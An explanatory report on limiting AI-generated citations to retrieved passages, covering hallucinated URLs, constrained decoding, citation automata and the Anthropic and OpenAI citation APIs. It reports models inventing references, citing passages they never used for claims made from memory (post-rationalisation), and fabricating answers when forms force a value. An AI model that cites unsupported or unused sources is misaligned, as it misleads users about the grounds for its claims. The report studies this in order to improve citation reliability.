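# Restricting AI citations to retrieved passages: what it prevents and what it leaves

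## The problem the restriction is meant to solve

Many AI systems answer questions with citations, which are numbers or links that point to web pages or documents. The language models that write these answers can invent references, such as titles nobody published or web addresses that don't lead to a page. One remedy is to give the model a set of labeled passages, called the retrieved set, and let it cite only items in that set. A citation limited in this way is a restricted citation.

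Restricting citations to retrieved passages is meant to stop a model from citing sources that don't exist. The model can still cite a real passage that doesn't support its sentence, and this error is harder to notice because the link works.

### From question to cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that RAG has two parts, a retriever that finds relevant documents and a generator, usually a language model, that uses them to write an answer. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine or document store, and places the passages it gets back in the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer and marks some statements, called claims, with citations.

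*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. On average, searches on ChatGPT returned about 28 page addresses per answer, and the answer cited four. On Claude, they returned about 17, and the answer cited about 3.5. So a citation is usually chosen from a dozen or more candidates, most of which never appear in the answer.

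### Writing a reference and picking one

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and chooses each one by how probable it is given the text so far. If it writes a reference this way, it produces a plausible title, then a surname that fits the field, then a year, and nothing in the process checks whether the result matches a real publication. The typical results fit the definition used by *CiteAnchor*, a 2026 system for detecting such references, which counts as fake both "a plausible title that nobody wrote" and a real title with the wrong authors.

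Models without search often fabricate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 count by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. The paper also mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

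When a model instead picks its citations from a list of retrieved passages, each passage comes with a short label, such as turn0file1, and the model outputs that label. Ordinary software then looks up the label and prints the matching title or link. The model doesn't write the address itself, so it can't misremember it. It could still write a label that isn't on the list, but software can discard such a label or mask the tokens that would spell it.

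### How many links lead nowhere

Adding search does not by itself remove invented references, because many systems show the model its search results and then let it write the links as free text. Rao and colleagues measured what comes out. They sorted web addresses (URLs) into classes:

- A non-resolving URL returns an error or fails to connect.
- A stale URL is a non-resolving one with a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. The page existed once.
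- A hallucinated URL is a non-resolving one with no archived copy from any date, so it likely never existed.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) gives an example of a stale source, in which a model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment at a US government domain that had gone offline months before. The reader gets a dead link, as with a fabricated citation, even though the model didn't invent anything.

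The main data come from DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English whose makers had already collected answers from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of them. Two were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report; the other eight were models with ordinary search. Hallucinated URLs made up 3% to 13% of the links, and non-resolving URLs 5% to 18%. The total for DRBench is 53,090 URLs, although the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number seems to cover the whole dataset. A selection of the results:

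| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

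Gemini's deep research agent sets the top of both ranges. Without it, the highest hallucinated share is 8.8%. It also accounts for the paper's finding that deep research agents invent links more often than search models (10.7% against 4.8%), since it supplied almost three quarters of the agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower share than six of the eight search models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

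The study's second part covers 168,021 URLs from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) that answered questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields. Of these URLs, 8.2% did not resolve, ranging from 4.2% for Gemini to 9.4% for Claude. These failures are not evidence that the models invented URLs, because Rao and colleagues took the URLs from the data fields in which the search tools report their sources, not from the models' prose. They give no hallucinated share for this part, so the 3–13% range comes only from DRBench.

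### Blind spots of the archive test

The test for whether a link is live can err in both directions. It misses some invented links because some web servers return status code 200, the code for success, even for pages that don't exist, so an invented address on such a site passes as live. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, non-existent paths on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200.

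Rao and colleagues also don't count URLs that return a 403 code (access refused) as non-resolving, because publishers often block automated visitors. They reopened 383 of these URLs in a real browser and judged 99.7% of them not dead. But most of those showed a paywall or a bot check, which proves that the site is running but not that the page exists.

The opposite error is to call a real page invented because nobody archived it. AlSum and colleagues, in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013), found that the Internet Archive held between 79% and 98% of the addresses in their samples. Coverage of news may be getting worse, since many US local papers now restrict the archive's crawlers, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). The main pipeline also counted a failed connection, such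 as a timeout, as non-resolving, so a real page that failed once and had no archived copy was classed as hallucinated. When the researchers retried a sample of failed connections from ExpertQA in a browser, about half turned out to be live or merely blocked.

Rao and colleagues are too confident in calling their rates conservative lower bounds. Amani and colleagues ran a slightly narrower version of the same test, which counted only explicit "not found" and "gone" responses, and their data give reason to doubt the claim. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 URLs, all of them returned by the search tool, so the model can't have made them up. Even so, 121 (1.8%) failed the test. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, 2.0% of URLs from search results failed, against 1.0% of the others. If the test detected only invented URLs, those from search results should have failed less often.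 The most likely explanation is that real pages disappeared before anyone archived them.

An error of one or two percentage points matters a good deal for a system with a measured rate of 3% but explains little of a 13% rate. Some of the systems on DRBench almost certainly invented links, but the exact rates are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

### Why systems with search still invent links

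A model with real search results in front of it can still write a web address that isn't among them. Rao and colleagues hypothesise that, over many steps of searching and summarising, a model may blend patterns from the pages it has retrieved into an address that looks right but leads to no page. Web addresses are easy to blend this way because many follow a template of site, year and a few words from the headline. Production systems may also write URLs from parametric memory, meaning whatever the model retains from training.

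The results for four OpenAI models with search fit the memory explanation. Each model had between roughly 18 and 35 dead links on DRBench, and none of them had an archived copy. A system that copies links from a search index should occasionally cite a page that has since gone offline, as the Claude models and OpenAI's deep research agent did. But the samples are small, and outsiders can't inspect how the products work. The authors suggest that OpenAI's agent may print only URLs it has visited, but they cannot verify this.

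Amani and colleagues found less room for invented citations in the conversations they studied. At most about 5% of the cited URLs on any of the four platforms came from outside the search results. On ChatGPT, 92.7% of cited URLs came from the search results with GPT-4o, and 99.9% with GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's logs attach citations only to search results, so its share is 100% by design.

Developers can also let the model write without restrictions and check the links afterwards. Rao and colleagues built a tool, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and they let three models call it while answering 435 ExpertQA questions. Non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors.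 It also depends on the model acting on the results, and in an earlier trial the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. For future work, Rao and colleagues suggest limiting models to URLs they have visited, which would prevent them from inventing URLs.

### Existence, support and use

All of this concerns whether there is anything at the other end of a citation. A reader usually wants more than that, and an invented example helps to keep the questions apart. Suppose a system answers a question about a new blood-pressure drug with this claim: "Over twelve weeks, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo." The retrieved set holds three real passages:

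- The results section of the trial's journal article, which gives the 9 mmHg difference at week twelve. The model took the claim from here.
- The trial's entry in a public registry, written before the trial began. It names the drug, the dose and the measurements planned, and has no results.
- A regulator's summary, which gives the same 9 mmHg difference. It had no effect on the answer: the model would have written the same sentence without it.

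Existence means the cited source is real and someone can find it. Support means the cited text, read in context, gives adequate grounds for the claim. Use means the cited text influenced what the model wrote.

| If the claim cites | Existence | Support | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| the journal article | yes | yes | yes |
| the registry entry | yes | no | no |
| the regulator's summary | yes | yes | no |

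The model could also have used the registry entry without the entry supporting the claim, for example by taking "twelve weeks" from it and filling in the 9 mmHg from memory. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, since it could be correct but cited to an invented link, or supported by the journal article but false because the article is wrong.

Existence, support and use each need a different check. To check existence, someone looks up the source. To check support, someone reads the passage beside the claim, and audits of deployed products have found many real pages that don't support the claims they are cited for. Use is the hardest to establish because the finished answer can look the same whether or not the model drew on the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital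 of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a document because it agrees. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and conjecture that detecting it requires examining the process that produced the citation as well as the citation itself. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes the same failure in search agents.

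The term "faithfulness" can mislead because papers define it differently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the answer causally depends on the cited document, which this report calls "use". Earlier work often applied the term to what this report calls "support".

A reader who only wants to verify the 9 mmHg figure has little reason to care whether the system used the regulator's summary, because the summary supports the figure either way. The difference matters more to someone who relies on the system to follow its documents. If the regulator corrected the summary, a system that had never drawn on it would keep giving the old number while citing the corrected page.

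If the system can cite only the three passages, any label the model picks leads to a document that exists, whatever the claim says. Rao and colleagues likewise say that retrieval from a known corpus rules out invented URLs "by construction". But the registry entry's label is as valid as the journal article's, so the restriction doesn't ensure that the cited document supports the claim.

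## How the restriction is enforced and what follows from it

The simplest way to restrict citations is to tell the model what it may cite. A typical instruction, from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), begins "Answer using ONLY the provided sources" and asks for a numbered citation after each claim and a fixed "I don't know" reply if the sources don't contain the answer. This can work well, as in the paper's example, where the sources covered Shakespeare's life and *Hamlet* but not *Romeo and Juliet*, and the model correctly declined to answer.

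An instruction makes some outputs more likely but rules none out, and a conflicting instruction can undo it. Blaise Albis-Burdige's open-source library citeformer restricts citation labels. It comes with a test in which a prompt instructs the model to cite sources 7 and 8, although the model has only six sources. Without the library's restriction, the model produced those citations every time.

Checking the labels after generation is more reliable. A program compares every label in the finished answer with the list of retrieved passages. The comparison is exact, so it catches every label that isn't on the list, as long as the model wrote the label in the expected format. The program then has to delete the bad label, replace it with a valid one, or discard the answer and have the model try again.

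Developers can also fix the list in advance with a schema, a template that the answer must fit. The schema might divide the answer into entries, each with a claim field and a source field, and allow only labels from the list in the source field. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says the model won't produce a value outside such a list. A schema can hold up to 1,000 such values, far more than the few dozen passages that a search usually returns. The guarantee applies only to complete answers, so the output may not fit the schema if the model reaches its length limit or refuses the request.

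*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, in OpenAI's launch tests, a new model with enforcement followed complex schemas 100% of the time, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better, so the tests can't show how much of the gap came from enforcement.

A provider can enforce a schema by rejecting answers that break it or by blocking invalid tokens while the model writes. For hosted models, citeformer's *Guarantees* page describes a provider's validator that rejects invalid answers, while its package page describes token-level blocking since late 2025. The difference matters little to the developer, who receives no invalid labels either way.

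### Blocking tokens during generation

Blocking invalid tokens is called constrained decoding. At each step, the model gives every token t in its vocabulary a probability p(t). Before the model picks one, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets all the others to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the "feasible mass" and show that masking shifts the distribution by log(1/Z) in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Masking changes almost nothing when Z is close to 1, but as Z approaches 0, the software forces the model onto tokens it had given almost no probability.

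An invented example shows what this does to a citation. A model has six passages and has just finished a sentence. Each label is a single token, and the model gives the most probability to label 7, which doesn't exist. The valid labels add up to 0.55, so the software divides each of them by 0.55:

| Next label | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (nonexistent) | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.545 |
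| 1 | 0.15 | 0.273 |
| Other valid labels | 0.10 | 0.182 |

Label 3 is now more likely than not, but only because masking removed label 7. The model has received no new evidence for passage 3, and label 3 is still twice as likely as label 1. If only passage 1 supports the sentence, masking raises the chance of citing it from 15% to 27% and the chance of wrongly citing passage 3 from 30% to 55%.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally improves final answers because it removes invalid outputs and moves their probability to valid ones. This is partly right for a single label, since dividing by Z can't make the correct label less likely if it is on the list. But the division also raises the probability of every wrong label on the list by the same factor.

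Recommender systems in which a model generates product identifiers are a real example of the same pattern. In a test on 500 target items in *SIDScope* (2026), masking cut the number of invalid identifiers among 25,000 candidates from 988 to zero. The candidates included the right item for 39 targets instead of 35, and the share found in the top 20 stayed at 4.2%.

Masking can also hide a sign that none of the six passages fits the sentence. The 0.45 on label 7 might have been such a sign, but the reader sees only an ordinary-looking label 3 in the finished answer. A developer could record Z and flag citations where it was low, but this would produce false alarms. Reddy and colleagues point out that Z is often low just because the format requires a particular bracket or quotation mark at that point.

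When labels are longer than one token, the system has to track which tokens can come next, usually with a prefix tree, or trie. The tree stores all valid identifiers, and those with the same beginning share a branch. *GRAFT* (2026), a system that generates identifiers of scientific papers, looks up the text written so far in the tree and gives zero probability to every token that doesn't continue a branch.

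The result is always a valid identifier, but not always the one to which the model gave the highest probability. In another invented example, there are two passages, 1 and 2. The model starts its label with the digit 1 with probability 0.6 and with the digit 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, it would close the label only 10% of the time and otherwise continue to a nonexistent label such as 12. After a 2, it would close the label 90% of the time. The complete label 1 therefore has a probability of 0.06, and the complete label 2 has a probability of 0.36. But the mask allows both digits, so it doesn't change the probabilities of the first step, and once the model has written a 1, it can only close the label. Label 1 therefore comes out 60% of the time. If the software instead discarded each invalid label and had the model start again, label 1 would come out 14% of the time.

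*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general result that masking tokens at each step isn't the same as sampling from the model's distribution over valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) makes the same criticism of constrained decoding for code. Single-token labels largely avoid the problem.

### An automaton for claims, identifiers and spans

Some systems make the model copy out the supporting text as well as name its source. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, do this with a finite-state automaton, a program that tracks which part of the output the model is writing and applies a different mask to each part. It has three states:

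| State | What the model writes | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a statement in the answer | any, including the one that opens a citation |
| Identifier | the label of a document | those that spell a label in the retrieved set |
| Span | a quotation of 20 to 512 characters | those that continue an exact stretch of the chosen document |

In the blood-pressure example from the previous section, the journal article is passage 1, the registry entry is passage 2 and the regulator's summary is passage 3. In the claim state, the model writes that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo over twelve weeks. When the model opens a citation, the automaton moves to the identifier state, where the model can write only 1, 2 or 3. It writes 2, and the automaton moves to the span state, where the model can copy only from the registry entry. It copies "Primary outcome: change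 in systolic pressure at week twelve." When it closes the citation, the automaton returns to the claim state.

The masks allowed every step and the quotation is exact, but the registry entry has no results, so it can't support the 9 mmHg figure. The identifier mask kept the model from citing a fourth passage, and the span mask kept it from misquoting the second. The model generated the figure in the claim state, where no mask applies.

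An automaton can't ensure that the model finishes, either. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a grammar guarantees what the decoder can emit but doesn't guarantee termination or correct meaning. When an attempt fails, Yeginbergen and colleagues' system retries up to three times, raising the temperature each time to make the choice of tokens more random. If the retries also fail, it prints a fixed sentence saying that it can't answer from the documents.

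### Looking up the text from a pointer

In the strongest method, the model writes only a pointer, such as passage 1, characters 2,140 to 2,236, and software copies the quotation from the stored document into the answer. Several commercial interfaces return citations of this kind. Software can produce titles, authors and dates in the same way. For example, citeformer stores them for each source and prints the bibliography itself.

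Database access alone doesn't provide this benefit. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model can still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic details while processing search results. With a pointer, the only errors it can make are choosing the wrong item or the wrong stretch of text. However, each identifier must refer to exactly one item. In GRAFT, one identifier can stand for several papers, which is tolerable in a ranked list of search results but useless for a citation.

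### The guarantees in formal terms

Let R = {d₁, …, dₙ} be the retrieved set and s a claim in the answer. A citation attached to s consists of an identifier i, a start position a, an end position b and the text q that the reader sees. A system that combines a restricted identifier with a lookup guarantees two conditions:

1. dᵢ ∈ R: the identifier belongs to a document in the retrieved set.
2. q = dᵢ[a:b]: the returned text equals the stored text of that document from position a to position b.

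Neither condition contains s, so both would still hold if someone replaced the claim with its opposite, that the drug raised systolic pressure by 9 mmHg.

*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constrained decoding, calls a method sound if every output satisfies the constraint and complete if every output that satisfies the constraint can appear. A sound citation grammar therefore never produces a nonexistent label, but if it is also complete, it allows every valid label after every sentence, including the labels of passages that don't support that sentence.

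The first condition gives the reader a real source only if the search tool returned one. The second condition applies to the stored copy, which may differ from the live page.

Structured output can be validly formatted and still have incorrect content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the model GLM-4.7 produced valid JSON, a common data format, 97.2% of the time but a completely correct response only 52.6% of the time. In one case the source gave a target age of 15 to 35 years, and a model filled in 25 to 35. The field was properly formatted, so the error could be found only by comparing it with the source.

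*OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of answers to biomedical research questions, found no detectable association across 879 answers between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer counted as grounded (risk ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). The audit concludes that checking that a cited paper exists wouldn't reveal these errors.

### What happens to the invented citations

When a restriction prevents a citation to a nonexistent source, something has to take its place. A second invented example shows why this matters. A model without any restriction writes 100 citations. Eight point to sources that don't exist, 20 point to real sources that don't support the claim, and 72 are fine. The developer can reassign the eight to real passages or drop them. Suppose that half of the reassigned citations land on passages that don't support the claim:

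| | Citations | Nonexistent | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Eight reassigned | 100 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Eight dropped | 92 | 0 | 20 | 72 |

With reassignment, the restriction reduces the number of bad citations from 28 to 24, but the share of citations that are unsupported rises from 20% to 24%. Without reassignment, the number of bad citations falls to 20, and the unsupported share rises to 21.7% (20 of 92). A reader who only clicks on links would catch eight of the 28 errors in the original answer and none in either of the others.

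Masking automatically reassigns invented labels, because the model must pick a valid label once it has opened a citation. A check after generation can drop the label instead. Reassignment gives a lower share of unsupported citations than dropping only if fewer than about 22% of the reassigned citations point to the wrong passage. That is unlikely if models invent labels mostly when no passage fits, but the example doesn't show whether they do. Dropping the labels leaves eight claims without a source, though readers can see that the source is missing.

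### When every sentence needs a citation

Under REQUIRED, citeformer's strictest policy, the grammar doesn't let the model end a sentence without a citation. If the search returned irrelevant passages, "the model has to cite them anyway", according to the library's documentation.

If no retrieved passage supports a claim, any citation the model gives for it will be unsupported, because the sentence must include at least one label from the retrieved set. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes this case, in which the response itself is flawed and complete evidence for it can't exist, from the case in which the response is good but the model cites badly. In the first case, the model can avoid an unsupported citation only by writing a different sentence that some passage does support. Even an accurate sentence such as "None of the passages gives a figure" would have to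 end with a citation.

Constraints on generated code cause similar damage when they exclude correct programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint that allowed the whole language improved results for two of three models and made no difference to the third. Constraints that excluded legitimate parts of the language could reduce correctness by up to 97%. A citation grammar that always requires a citation has the same defect when none is warranted.

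The fix is to let the model leave a claim uncited. OpenAI requires every field in a schema to have a value, but a developer can permit "null" as the source. citeformer's AUTO policy makes citations optional throughout, and QUOTES_ONLY requires them only after direct quotations. A system can also decline to answer the question at all. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) counts a question as answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one claim of the reference answer. For any other question, it treats a refusal with no claims and no citations as the correct response.

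Whether models take such an option is a separate matter. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with a count of likes and replies but no text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Nothing in the input could answer this, so any concrete answer was an invention. The models answered in free text, in a form where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form where every field needed a real answer. The share of invented answers was as follows:

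| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form without a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Only GPT-5.5 fits Usman's conclusion well that the form itself causes invention. It was almost always honest in free text, invented an answer every time the form left no alternative, and stopped when the form offered one. The open-weight models already invented answers about 91% of the time in free text, so the form had little room to raise that rate. Haiku and Opus kept their rates low in the last column mostly by breaking the format and explaining in prose why they couldn't fill in the form. Strictly enforced masking would have prevented that.

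In a further test, Usman enforced the form with constrained decoding on five open-weight models and made "insufficient evidence" an allowed value. None of the models chose it on the three fields that mattered, in 40 trials each. Two of them chose it 12 times between them, always on a minor field about how controversial the post was. Usman interprets this as models avoiding the option wherever choosing it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models did not detect that the replies were missing, since the same five invented answers in 82% to 100% of the free-text trials.

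In a second set of tests, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented a value in all 20 trials. The field for a customer quotation accepted any text, and there the model never invented one but wrote that none was available. A citation label is also chosen from a fixed list, so a model cannot use it to say that nothing is available.

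This evidence is all by analogy. Usman, a single independent researcher, tested questions about mood and opinion, and a model may behave differently when it chooses a passage. A test with citations would also have to control for length, because longer answers have room for more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of references that models invent, includes a suitable control. Some of its prompts ask for citations or permit uncertainty, while another asks for an equally long answer and doesn't mention sources. For now, the safest conclusion is that an option to abstain makes a correct output possible, but a developer has to test whether a particular model uses it.

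### Gaps that the design leaves open

The restriction covers only the citation slot. In the claim state, no mask applies, so the model can write any words, including the name of a study. It could write "A 2019 trial in Sweden found the same effect" and cite passage 1, which is real, even if nobody ever ran the trial. No software looks up references made in the sentence itself, so a developer who wants to catch invented ones has to search the prose for names of works and check them separately.

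A false reference can also come from the retrieved set. If a web page cites a paper that doesn't exist and the model repeats the reference, the model's citation correctly points to the page, and the page does contain the reference. Published papers can contain false references too. According to citeformer's package page, the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference accepted about 50 papers with fake references written by AI. The library's documentation acknowledges that it can't correct for bad sources.

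It can also be unclear how much text a label covers. "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg and was safe in patients over 75," followed by a citation to the journal article, makes two claims. The article might support only the first, and a reader who finds the figure there may well trust the rest. Rules about sentence form can make this worse. citeformer's REQUIRED policy limits sentences to 240 characters by default to keep small models from generating endlessly. It cuts off longer sentences mid-clause and puts the citation there.

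Exact quotation doesn't prevent quotation out of context. Suppose the journal article contains the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 75." A pointer to the words "the drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 75" satisfies both formal conditions, but the reader sees a verbatim quotation that reverses the article's finding. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this case but not one in which the next sentence withdraws the claim. Larger spans keep more of the context but give the reader more to read before finding the relevant words.

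Finally, most systems place the label after the sentence. A language model doesn't go back to revise tokens it has already written, so the claim is fixed before the model writes the label. If the claim came from memory, any citation it adds is a post-rationalisation. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they had made from memory.

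Developers can list the source before the claim in a schema, and OpenAI's models will fill in the fields in that order. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and has the model copy a complete sentence from the passages before it writes the claim, using a prefix tree to keep the copy exact. In one version, a separate model writes the claim and sees only the copied sentences, not the rest of the passages.

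Choosing the source before writing the claim conflicts with a common remedy for the distortion that masking causes. Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unrestricted draft first and then convert it to the required format under masking. With a one-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. If the method were applied to citations, the model would word each claim before the restriction on labels took effect. Choosing the source first avoids that, but the model can still add a detail from memory when it writes the claim.

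## What commercial citation interfaces return and promise

Developers can get restricted citations without building a prefix tree or an automaton, because several AI companies offer them through an API (application programming interface). The developer's program sends documents or questions to the company's model and receives an answer with citations attached. The documentation for these interfaces is good evidence of how they work and what the companies guarantee, but it can't establish how often the citations are right, because the companies wrote it to explain their products and picked the examples.

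### One request to Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched its citation feature in January 2025. The main example in its developer documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, is a document of two sentences: "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A developer sends it to the model with citations switched on and asks what color the grass and the sky are. The request then goes through four steps:

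1. Anthropic's software splits the document into sentences, a process called chunking. A sentence is the smallest unit the model can cite, but the model can join consecutive sentences into a longer passage.
2. The model reads the sentences and the question and writes its answer. Wherever it cites, it writes a reference in a standardized internal format, which Anthropic doesn't publish there.
3. A parser, a program that picks out these references, converts each one into a document number and a position. It puts the source text at that position into a field called cited_text.
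4. The developer receives the answer in blocks. The block "the grass is green" comes with a citation, while the connecting word "and" comes without one.

The first citation covers characters 0 to 20 of the document, and the second covers characters 20 to 36. The words in cited_text don't count toward the output tokens the developer pays for. This fits the pointer method from the previous section, in which the model picks a location and software supplies the quotation.

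Willison (2025) tried the feature on one of his own blog posts and published the output in *Anthropic's new Citations API*. One citation covers characters 288 to 531, and the quotation's length matches, at 243 characters. But the quotation begins "I'm relieved that this has changed completely" and doesn't include what "this" refers to, so the reader has to open the post to find out.

For a PDF, the position is a range of pages instead of characters. A developer can also divide a document into blocks of any size, which Anthropic calls custom content, and the position is then a range of block numbers.

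The size of the blocks affects how easily a reader can check a citation. Anthropic's *Citations* (dated 2024, though the feature came later) is a notebook of worked examples that uses help articles from an invented shop, PetWorld. In one example, a customer who has just checked out asks for a tracking number. With sentence chunking, the model cites two sentences, one about the email PetWorld sends after shipping and one about contacting support after 48 hours. It then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet.

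When each article is a single block, the citation returns all six sentences of the article and covers the whole answer, which now includes advice to wait if fewer than 48 hours have passed. The advice is sensible, but it isn't in the article, and a reader has to read all six sentences to find that out. In the first version, the model kept its own inference outside the cited block.

### What the model reads but can't cite

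A developer can attach a title and a "context" note to each document, which the model can read but not cite. In one of the notebook's examples, the context note for an article about PetWorld's loyalty program says that the article is a year out of date and that the model should tell the user. The model's answer ends with such a warning, without a citation. The note clearly influenced the answer, but a reader can't see that from the response. The same field could hold a figure or an interpretation of the document, and a reader couldn't trace that either.

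Claude can process the images in a PDF, but Anthropic lets it cite only text, so a number it reads off a chart has no citable source. A scanned PDF without extractable text can't be cited at all.

Even for an ordinary PDF, the "exact" quotation comes from text that software extracted, which can differ from the page. In the notebook, the extraction replaced the hyphen in "self-improvement" with an invisible control character, so the quotation printed as "selfimprovement". The notebook's code for highlighting quotations has to remove that character before it searches the page.

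Whether a response contains citations also depends on the model. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might cite less than other Claude models unless the user explicitly asked for citations. Missing citations matter most when a developer extracts data, such as the dates and amounts in a contract, and needs a source for each value. Anthropic recommends asking the model for one line per field and checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. If the developer requests only JSON, the response may contain few or no citations.

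As of May 2026, a schema couldn't fill this gap, because the API returned an error if a request combined citations with Structured Outputs, Anthropic's feature for enforcing a schema. Citations have to interrupt the text, and a strict schema doesn't allow interruptions.

### From valid pointers to supported claims

Anthropic's clearest guarantee is in the May 2026 version of its *Citations*, which says that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" because software parses the references and extracts the quoted text. The notebook gives the same guarantee by stating that the feature won't return a location the developer didn't provide.

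This amounts to the two formal conditions from the previous section, that the document is in the retrieved set and that the quotation matches the stored text. Anthropic doesn't mention a token mask in these pages, so the model may be able to write an invalid reference that the parser has to handle. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens to the claim in that case.

The documentation already included the sentence about valid pointers in 2025, when Anthropic offered the feature on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main text of the November 2026 version doesn't include it, but this doesn't show that Anthropic withdrew the guarantee, because in May the sentence was in a tip box outside the main text.

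The November version opens with the broader description that citations return "the exact passages that support each claim". Taken literally, this means that every claim has a citation and that every citation supports its claim. Anthropic can't mean the first part literally, because it also warns about fields without citations.

The second promise, "support each claim", has no mechanism behind it. In the steps Anthropic describes, the parser uses a reference to find text in a document but doesn't compare that text with the claim. If the model cited the registry entry as support for the 9 mmHg figure in the blood-pressure example, the parser would still return an exact quotation. The phrase is better read as describing the citations' purpose.

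Still, returning the source text helps in this case, because a reader who sees the registry's sentence next to the claim can notice that the sentence doesn't include the 9 mmHg figure. Willison argues that direct quotations protect relatively well against invented details, since users can confirm that the words come from the documents. But this protection also requires users to compare the quotation with the claim.

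Anthropic also claims that the feature cites better than prompting does. In its launch announcement, the company reported that the feature outperformed most custom implementations and raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% (Anthropic, 2025). According to its documentation, the feature is significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotes than a purely prompt-based approach, and in the notebook it claims higher recall and precision.

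All of these claims come from Anthropic's own tests, and it appears not to have published its methods. Outsiders don't know the test questions, the prompts Anthropic used for comparison or how it defined recall accuracy. "Up to 15%" is the best case, and it could mean percentage points or a relative increase. The claim is plausible, since a company can train its models on its own citation format, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it without these details.

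The announcement also quotes the chief executive of a customer, the financial software company Endex, who said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. If every pointer is valid, one would expect a drop to zero. However, the figure combines two kinds of error and doesn't appear to count real passages that fail to support a claim. Endex also got 20% more references per response, and any of the additional references could fail to support its claim.

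### OpenAI's instructions for developers

OpenAI leaves more of the work to developers who supply their own sources. In its *Citation Formatting* guide, it tells them to give each source a stable identifier, such as turn0file1. The first number identifies the search or other tool call that returned the source, and the second identifies the item within that call's results. The model writes the identifier between special characters that mark the start and end of a citation, and can add a line range such as L8-L13.

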